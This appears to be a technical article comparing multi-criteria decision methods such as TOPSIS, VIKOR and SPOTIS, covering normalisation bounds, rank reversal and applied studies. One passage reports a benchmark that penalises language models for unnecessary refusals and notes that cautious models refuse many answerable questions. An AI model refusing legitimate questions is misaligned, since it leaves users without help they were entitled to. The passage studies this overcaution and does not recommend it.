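|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 0.478 (1st) | 0.633 (4th) |
| Volkswagen | 0.556 (2nd) | 0.607 (2nd) |
| Suzuki | 0.578 (3rd) | 0.632 (3rd) |
| Opel | 0.580 (4th) | 0.581 (1st) |

The Toyota and the Opel swap places, while the Volkswagen stays second and the Suzuki third. The Opel costs €490 more than the Toyota, which is 24.5% of the published price scale but only 2.45% of the scale that starts at zero. The range for boot space is unchanged, so the Opel's much larger boot is now enough to put it first. Dezert and colleagues' own method therefore gives, with these bounds, the same winner that they call counter-intuitive when ordinary TOPSIS produces it.

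With SPOTIS, a user can undo the effect of a wider range by raising the criterion's weight in proportion. If the worst penalty is 2 and the penalty has twice the weight of the benefit, A and B tie again. With TOPSIS, the same correction gives A a score of 0.759 and B a score of 0.776. The two options are again equally far from the ideal point, but the anti-ideal point has moved to a penalty of 2, and B is farther from it.

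TOPSIS can even change the ranking when both ranges grow by the same factor. If the largest benefit and the worst penalty are both 2, SPOTIS still ties A and B, but TOPSIS puts A ahead by 0.567 to 0.552. Users of TOPSIS therefore have to justify both bounds, not just their ratio.

### What can justify a bound

Zero is often a natural end for a scale. It is the best value for a penalty, such as injuries or pollution, and the worst value for a benefit. Zero on both describes doing nothing, which is neither the ideal nor the anti-ideal point. The ideal point combines zero penalty with the largest benefit, and the anti-ideal point combines zero benefit with the worst penalty, but there is seldom a natural largest number of injuries.

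A physical limit is the easiest bound to defend. The share of patients who suffer a side effect cannot exceed 100%, so no future drug can fall outside the scale. But the limit doesn't reflect how bad the side effect is. The scale ends at 100% for both headaches and strokes, so a user who gives them the same weight treats them as equally serious.

A legal threshold, such as a limit on a factory's emissions, is public and does not depend on the options. It suits a decision in which every option must comply. But a factory just inside the limit scores almost as badly as possible on emissions, even if the harm is small. Tightening the limit also makes the same emissions count for more. If the limit fell from 1 to 0.6, B would overtake A, although both would still comply.

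When there is no limit of either kind, an analyst can use the worst credible case. Dezert and colleagues suggest asking experts for the bounds, then testing how far they can move before the ranking changes. They consider a general method for choosing bounds an open question. The test is useful, but it may show that the ranking depends entirely on the bounds. Here, the choice between A and B depends on whether the worst credible penalty is 0.9 or 1.1, so an analyst who is unsure which value is right cannot tell which option should win.

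This approach also has a perverse effect, because a more pessimistic bound makes actual penalties count for less. Suppose one expert puts the worst credible penalty at 1 and a more pessimistic colleague puts it at 2. With the bound at 2, every actual penalty looks smaller, so A, the more harmful option, wins. Similarly, after a disaster sets a new record, an analyst who follows Yang would extend the scale, and ordinary accidents would count for less. In TOPSIS, the analyst can correct only part of this effect by reconsidering the weights whenever the range changes.

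A stated aspiration is closer to a value judgement. Monat's television buyer, for example, decided which prices deserved 10 points and which deserved none. Costa and colleagues recommend this approach for repeated decisions with stable standards, such as choosing suppliers, but acknowledge that it requires more knowledge and effort from the user. The user should state the aspirations before seeing the options, because otherwise an irrelevant option may still influence the bounds.

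Wherever the bounds come from, equal weights are appropriate only if the largest benefit on the scale would exactly offset the worst penalty. If it would offset only half of that penalty, halving the bound for the worst penalty corrects the mismatch, provided no option has a penalty worse than the new bound.

### Outliers and ranges much wider than the data

With observed bounds, a single extreme option can stretch a scale so far that the differences among the others almost disappear. Fixed bounds can shrink these differences permanently. Costa and colleagues give the example of marks that can run from 0 to 100 but actually run from 15 to 40, in a field where 35 is high. The gap between the weakest and strongest candidates then covers a quarter of the scale.

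Ceballos and colleagues had a much more extreme case when they ranked 66,845 plots in Murcia, Spain, as sites for solar farms. They used ten criteria and gave area a weight of 12.7%. The plots ranged from 1,000 to 1,869,382 square metres, but three-quarters of them were no larger than 12,261. On a min-max scale over the full range, those three-quarters occupy the lowest 0.6%. A plot of 12,261 square metres is more than five times as large as one of 2,293, but the two differ by only 0.5% of the scale.

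A developer who could use at most 50,000 square metres might set that as the best figure and treat all larger plots as equal to it. The smallest three-quarters of plots would then occupy 23% of the scale. A logarithmic scale over the full range would give them 33%, but it would also make going from 1,000 to 2,000 square metres worth as much as going from 900,000 to 1.8 million. Either choice may be sensible, but each changes the value of an extra square metre.

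The flywheel example of Aires and Ferreira shows how a wide domain can make a ranking stable for a poor reason. They compare ten materials, with a price domain of 1,000 to 500,000. One material costs about 315,000 and the others at most about 36,000, so those nine lie in about the lowest 7% of the scale. In ordinary TOPSIS with vector normalisation, deleting the expensive material makes the price differences among the others about seven times as large, and two low-ranked materials change places. R-TOPSIS avoids this reversal because the nine prices stay close together on its scale whether or not the expensive material is included. As a result, price hardly affects the order of the nine, despite its stated weight of 10%.

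Costa and colleagues use desired levels to limit the influence of outliers. Among their ten options, A3 has a value of 150 on the third criterion, where no other option exceeds 99. They cap all four criteria at 80 and keep the observed worst values. A3 then drops from fourth place to ninth, and A4 replaces A5 as the winner, with a score of 0.876 against 0.805.

The outlier explains only part of this change. The cap of 80 lowers ten of the forty figures in the table, including three of A5's. Capping only the third criterion, at 100, also removes the outlier, but A5 stays first with 0.762, ahead of A4 with 0.699 and A7 with 0.677. A4 ranks first under the cap of 80 because the user has declared that anything above 80 adds no value. That may be true of a bridge that is already strong enough for any load it will carry, but a user who only wants to limit the effect of an extreme figure has no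 reason to accept it.

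## Other rules for the same choice, and evidence from use

An analyst weighing a benefit against a penalty can replace TOPSIS with VIKOR, its closest alternative, or with one of several simpler rules. The table applies these methods to the options from the running example, with fixed bounds of 0 and 1, and equal weights where a method needs weights. A lower VIKOR score is better.

| Rule | N (0, 0) | A (0.8, 0.5) | B (0.5, 0.2) | M (1, 1) | Winner |
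|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPSIS | 0.500 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.500 | A and B |
| b − p | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | A and B |
| b − 2p | 0 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −1 | B |
| b(1 − p) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | A and B |
| Smaller of b and 1 − p | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | A and B |
| Largest b with p at most 0.3 | 0 | excluded | 0.50 | excluded | B |
| VIKOR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A and B |

In five of the seven rows, A ties with B and N ties with M, because these rules treat gaining the benefit and avoiding the penalty alike. Only b − 2p and the limit break the ties, because they require the user to decide how much the penalty matters.

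### What each rule asks of the user

The rule b − λp needs a penalty rate, λ, which is the amount of benefit that cancels one unit of penalty. If the benefit is in pounds and the penalty in injuries, λ is a price per injury, and the user doesn't need to set bounds. The rule is additive, so it satisfies preferential independence, and other options cannot change how it orders any two. A larger penalty always lowers the score, even beyond the worst value anyone expected. Doing nothing ties with M only when λ = 1, meaning the user has judged that M's benefit and penalty cancel. At λ = 1 and λ = 2, the rule ranks (0.4, 0.58) above (0.8, 1), whereas TOPSIS prefers the second option, which has the maximal penalty. But like TOPSIS, the rule lets a large enough benefit make up for a severe penalty.

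The product b(1 − p) suits cases where the penalty is the chance of losing the benefit. If a grant is worth b and the funder withdraws it with probability p, the product is the average gain. The user doesn't have to weight the penalty against the benefit, since doubling every benefit leaves the order unchanged, but does have to define zero benefit and total loss. When both factors are positive, the logarithm of the product is a sum, so an additive value function gives the same ranking. With options written as (b, p), the product ranks (0.4, 0.58) above (0.8, 1), with scores of 0.168 and 0.

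The product, benefit × (1 − penalty), is useless for deciding whether to act at all. Doing nothing scores 0, which is the same as (0, 0.9), an option that only does harm, and less than (0.01, 0.99). When the penalty is above 1, the second factor is negative, so extra benefit lowers the score. For example, (0.5, 3) scores −1 and (1, 3) scores −2.

One rule scores an option by the smaller of b and 1 − p. The user has to put both criteria on a common scale of satisfaction, so that a benefit of 0.4 is as disappointing as a penalty of 0.6. No benefit can then make up for a terrible penalty. But because the rule ignores the larger figure, it ties (1, 0.5) with (0.5, 0.5), although the first dominates the second, and it ties doing nothing with (0, 1), the worst point. With three criteria, a very low figure that two options share can turn a clear preference between them into a tie. Preferential independence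 therefore fails here too, though changing the shared figure never reverses the order.

A limit on the penalty requires a single number and excludes M. Penalties within the limit don't affect the ranking. With a limit of 0.3, an option with benefit 0.51 and penalty 0.3 beats one with benefit 0.5 and no penalty, and any permitted option with some benefit beats doing nothing.

#### VIKOR

VIKOR starts from the weighted shortfalls from the ideal point. For a benefit-penalty pair with equal weights, these are 0.5(1 − b) and 0.5p. Their sum is S and the larger of the two is R, so A has S = 0.35 and R = 0.25. The method then rescales both measures by their lowest and highest values on the list and combines them:

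Q = v(S − S_min)/(S_max − S_min) + (1 − v)(R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min)

The user chooses v, usually 0.5, which sets how much the total shortfall counts relative to the largest single shortfall. This addresses Opricovic and Tzeng's complaint that TOPSIS has no way to weight its two distances. VIKOR yields a single winner only if that option leads the runner-up by at least 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of options, and also ranks first on S or R. Otherwise the result is a short list.

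VIKOR avoids the maximal-penalty fault, since (0.8, 1) is worse than (0.4, 0.58) on both S and R. With equal weights it still ties doing nothing with M. It is also open to rank reversal even when the bounds on the criteria are fixed, because the lowest and highest S and R still come from the list. In this example v = 0.5, and one of the two original options dominates each newcomer:

| List | Q of (1, 0.7) | Q of (0.6, 0.4) |
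|---|---|---|
| These two only | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| With (1, 0.8) | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| With (1, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.375 | 0.100 |

Adding (1, 0.8) stretches the range of R, which makes the large penalty of (1, 0.7) count for less. Adding (0.4, 0.6) stretches the range of S and puts (0.6, 0.4) ahead. Fixing the bounds therefore prevents reversal in TOPSIS but not in VIKOR.

### A penalty rate as the price of a limit

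People often find a limit easier to state than a penalty rate. The two are closely related, and in the running example each option wins for a range of either:

| Winner | Penalty rate λ | Limit on the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| M | below 0.4 | 1 |
| A | 0.4 to 1 | from 0.5 to just under 1 |
| B | 1 to 2.5 | from 0.2 to just under 0.5 |
| N | above 2.5 | below 0.2 |

The match becomes exact if the user can mix options. Suppose a hospital treats many patients, can give drug A to some and drug B to others, and must keep the average penalty at or below 0.35. Giving each drug to half the patients meets the limit and yields an average benefit of 0.65. Raising the limit by 0.01 lets the hospital move more patients from B to A, which adds 0.01 to the average benefit. Each extra unit of penalty allowed therefore adds benefit at a rate of 1, and λ = 1 is exactly the rate at which A and B tie.

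Without mixing, a limit can select an option that no penalty rate would. If (0.6, 0.35) is added to the list and the limit stays at 0.35, the new option wins because it has more benefit than B and the limit excludes A. Under b − λp, it beats B only if λ is below 0.67 and beats A only if λ is above 1.33, so it never comes first. Mixing is not possible when the choice is made only once or when the limit must hold for every patient, so the user then has to apply the limit directly.

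*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship to score language models that may refuse to answer. Refusing is the right response to half of its 15,000 questions. A correct answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point. A wrong answer loses L points, where L depends on the harm the error could do and has a median of 2. An unnecessary refusal loses C_R points, because the user must then seek help elsewhere.

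To justify C_R, Lei and colleagues suppose that a support service can handle only a certain number of unnecessary refusals, and that a model maximises its points within that limit. By linear programming duality, the limit is equivalent to subtracting a fixed penalty for each unnecessary refusal. The penalty equals the points the model would gain if the limit allowed one more unnecessary refusal, and it is zero if the model does not reach the limit. The proof allows random choices between answering and refusing, just as the hospital mixes drugs.

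The penalty for refusing an answerable question, C_R, lowers the confidence a model needs before it should answer. For an answerable question, the best policy is to answer when the probability of being right is at least (L − C_R)/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. If L = 5, that threshold is 83% when C_R = 0, 50% when C_R = 2 and 17% when C_R = 4. The main results use C_R = 2, which equals the penalty for a wrong answer to a question of median harm. If such a question is known to be answerable, the best policy is always to guess.

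Lei and colleagues rescored 20 models with penalties from 0 to 64. The ranking changed little between 0.5 and 4, noticeably from 8 and substantially from 16. Low penalties favour cautious models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which correctly refused 90% of the questions that called for refusal but correctly answered only 61% of the answerable ones. High penalties favour GPT-5.6 Sol, which correctly refused 62% and correctly answered 75%.

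The penalty rate that matches a given limit depends on the available options. If drug A became unavailable, the hospital would have to mix B with M, and the rate matching its limit would fall from 1 to 0.625. Similarly, two language models with the same refusal budget can have different matching rates, so scoring both at C_R = 2 does not hold them to the same budget. A user whose constraint is a fixed capacity should compare the models at that capacity.

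### How far TOPSIS agrees with other methods

Zanakis, Solomon and colleagues (1998), in *Multi-attribute decision making*, studied how often eight methods reverse rankings and how similar the methods' results are. They varied the number of options, the number of criteria and the distribution of the weights, and compared the results using twelve measures of similarity. The AHP versions were the most similar to additive weighting, and ELECTRE and the weighted product were the least similar. TOPSIS behaved more like AHP than like ELECTRE or the weighted product, except in problems with few criteria.

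Ciardiello and Genovese point out that the 1998 study used additive weighting as its reference because it is simple. How closely a method matches additive weighting therefore describes the method but doesn't measure its accuracy. They also find that some applied studies report nearly identical rankings from TOPSIS and additive weighting, while others report very different ones.

The nine similarity measures in their own experiment cover whether the methods pick the same top options, how far options move between rankings, and how many pairs change places. TOPSIS with Manhattan distance ranks options as a weighted sum does, so the near-perfect agreement under that distance adds no information.

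Random data also make methods look more alike than they may be in a hard decision. When one option dominates another, every rule that respects dominance ranks the two the same way. If the figures are random and independent, this happens in a quarter of pairs with three criteria, one in 32 with six, and one in 256 with nine. This probably explains part of the drop in agreement that Ciardiello and Genovese found as they added criteria. An analyst normally removes dominated options before making a difficult choice, which also removes the pairs on which these rules must agree.

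When nobody knows the correct ranking, agreement between rules shows that the result does not depend on which of the tested formulas the analyst uses. The analyst can then choose the simplest one and explain it to the people affected, but agreement cannot show that the inputs are right. In the running example, five rules agree that A and B tie, but a person for whom one unit of penalty cancels two units of benefit should choose B. Disagreement is often more useful, because it reveals a judgement that the user has yet to make.

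Some researchers test methods against requirements that any good method should meet. In *Development and Evaluation of Five Fuzzy Multi-Attribute Decision-Making Methods*, Triantaphyllou and Lin (1996) adapted two forms of AHP, a weighted sum, a weighted product and TOPSIS to accept imprecise figures, then judged each by two criteria. All five were inaccurate, to differing degrees, so a majority vote among them would have been a poor guide.

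### TOPSIS against planning ahead

A simulation that tracks what happens after each choice can measure how well the choices worked. *Optimal Sequential Decision-Making for Error Propagation Mitigation in Digital Twins* (Najafi and Mirzaei, 2026) compares TOPSIS with other ways of controlling a digital twin, a virtual model that receives data from a real machine. The twin is healthy or has one of three faults: noisy sensors, a wrong model of the machine's dynamics, or drift. A controller can make one of five repairs or do nothing. It receives only a label from a classifier, which labels the healthy state and drift correctly more than 99% of the time but noisy sensors only 21% of the time.

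The TOPSIS controller scores the five repairs on five criteria, including the expected gain in performance, stability and cost. Its rivals were:

- a planner that knows the true state, which sets an upper limit on performance;
- a planner that sees only the labels, keeps a probability for each state and considers future consequences (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP);
- a simple rule that makes the standard repair after the classifier reports the same fault twice in a row.

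Each controller ran 1,000 times for 20 simulated seconds. An action counts as wrong if it differs from what the fully informed planner would do.

| Controller | Mean return | Time healthy | Time with a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that knows the state | 99.4 | 99.5% | 0% |
| POMDP planner | 93.9 | 94.0% | 8.7% |
| Simple rule | 81.6 | 87.2% | 21.4% |
| TOPSIS | 72.9 | 81.2% | 63.7% |
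| Never repair | 66.6 | 52.5% | 47.5% |

(Najafi and Mirzaei print 100% as the last figure, but doing nothing is correct in a healthy system, so their definition gives 47.5%.)

TOPSIS kept the system healthy for much longer than never repairing did, but it earned little more because it made many unnecessary repairs. The system was faulty for only 18.8% of the time, so the controller was repairing a healthy system for at least 45% of the total time. TOPSIS did not rank doing nothing as an option. A separate test chose it when the system looked healthy enough. Otherwise, the controller made the top-ranked repair, even if no repair was worthwhile.

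Najafi and Mirzaei attribute the 21-point gap between TOPSIS and the POMDP planner to planning and keeping probabilities. The simple rule does neither, yet closes 8.7 points of that gap. They also blame misread labels, but the classifier rarely misreads a healthy system, so misreadings cannot explain most of the unnecessary repairs. The third cause they mention is a requirement to keep each action for at least half a second, which is unrelated to the TOPSIS formula.

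The comparison also favours the planners, because they maximise the return used to measure success, while TOPSIS uses its own criteria and weights. Najafi and Mirzaei set the rewards and the repair success rates by judgement, although the order of the controllers mostly stayed the same when they varied these figures. The results are good reason not to use a one-off ranking to control a system that changes over time. They are little evidence on whether TOPSIS is worse than other one-off scores, since Najafi and Mirzaei did not test a weighted sum of the same five criteria.

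### Ranking language models

*RankLLM* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used TOPSIS to rank language models at sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive, neutral or negative. Six models were each given two prompts, one that asked directly for an answer and a chain-of-thought prompt that guided the model through steps. Each of the 12 combinations of model and prompt analysed three sets of 1,000 Twitter comments, on artificial general intelligence, football and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

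The six criteria were closeness to human labels, compliance with the requested format, consistency over repeated answers, the size of the differences between those answers, robustness to typing errors in the prompt, and steadiness of response time. The bounds and weights both come from the observed data. An entropy formula gives a criterion more weight when its high figures are concentrated in a few combinations. Adding or removing one combination can therefore change the normalisation, both reference points and all six weights. A score of 0.97 means that a combination is close to the best figures among these 12, which may or may not be good enough for a user.

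As a check, Xue and colleagues repeated the ranking on a public data set with existing labels and reported similar trends. Their figures only weakly support this. GPT-4-turbo with the chain-of-thought prompt ranked first, first and fourth on the original sets but tenth on the public one. GPT-3.5-turbo with the same prompt rose from eighth, sixth and eighth to first. Rank correlations were 0.82 to 0.89 among the three original sets, but only 0.38 to 0.58 between those sets and the public one. Xue and colleagues suggest the public set's coarser labels explain the difference.

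The scoring method may have contributed. On the public set the winner scores 0.998, the runner-up 0.573 and everyone else 0.112 or less, which would happen if one criterion had nearly all the weight. Xue and colleagues take reciprocals of two penalties, which can produce such a criterion. Suppose three models have penalties of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.2. Min-max normalisation, with the lowest penalty scored as 1, gives 1, 0.95 and 0, but taking reciprocals first gives 1, 0.47 and 0. The reciprocal exaggerates the best model's lead, and the entropy formula tends to give more weight to a criterion with a clear leader.

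In *When Is Smaller Greener?*, Siraj and Barbati (2026) use TOPSIS more cautiously, to choose a model for an AI agent that performs a multi-step task. Their criteria are energy, cost and time per completed task, including failed attempts. If a model gets each step right with probability ρ and uses r units of a resource per step, a task of n steps uses rn/ρⁿ units per success. A model with 95% reliability per step completes a 20-step task on 36% of attempts, and one with 99% reliability on 82%, so a model that uses less of a resource per step can use more per completed task.

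They treat reliability as a constraint. If a payment cannot be undone, for example, the user can require a minimum chance of success, and no saving in energy can compensate for missing it. They then remove dominated models and rank the rest with a weighted sum, using TOPSIS as a check. In an example with invented figures and a 60-step task, the two methods choose the same winner for 97% of all possible weights. (Their pilot with 15 real models did not test this ranking step.)

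The bounds are the best and worst figures among the models that survive the dominance check, and this affects both methods in the same way. Three of the invented models matter here, with reliabilities of 97%, 99% and 99.5% per step. Their published per-step figures give these scores with equal weights:

| Task length | Method | Small model (97%) | Medium model (99%) | Large model (99.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
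| 49 steps | Weighted sum | 0.667 | 0.333 | removed |
| 49 steps | TOPSIS | 0.586 | 0.414 | removed |
| 50 steps | Weighted sum | 0.667 | 0.773 | 0.333 |
| 50 steps | TOPSIS | 0.586 | 0.739 | 0.414 |

Increasing the task length from 49 to 50 steps changes the recommendation from the small model to the medium one, although the energy, cost and time of those two models hardly change. The medium model dominates the large one at 49 steps, but at 50 the large model becomes 0.1 seconds faster per completed task, so it passes the dominance check. Its high energy use and cost then stretch those two scales, which shrinks the medium model's disadvantage against the small one. The large model itself ranks last. Siraj and Barbati warn that the same weights can express different trade-offs at different task lengths, but their check cannot detect this problem because both methods reverse their rankings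 together.

Fixed bounds remove the jump. If energy runs from 0 to 40 watt-hours, cost from 0 to 300 cents and time from 0 to 600 seconds, the medium model wins under both methods at both lengths. The weighted sum puts it ahead by 0.653 to 0.649 at 49 steps and by 0.642 to 0.631 at 50. Other bounds could put the small model first, but the large model could no longer affect which of the two ranks higher.
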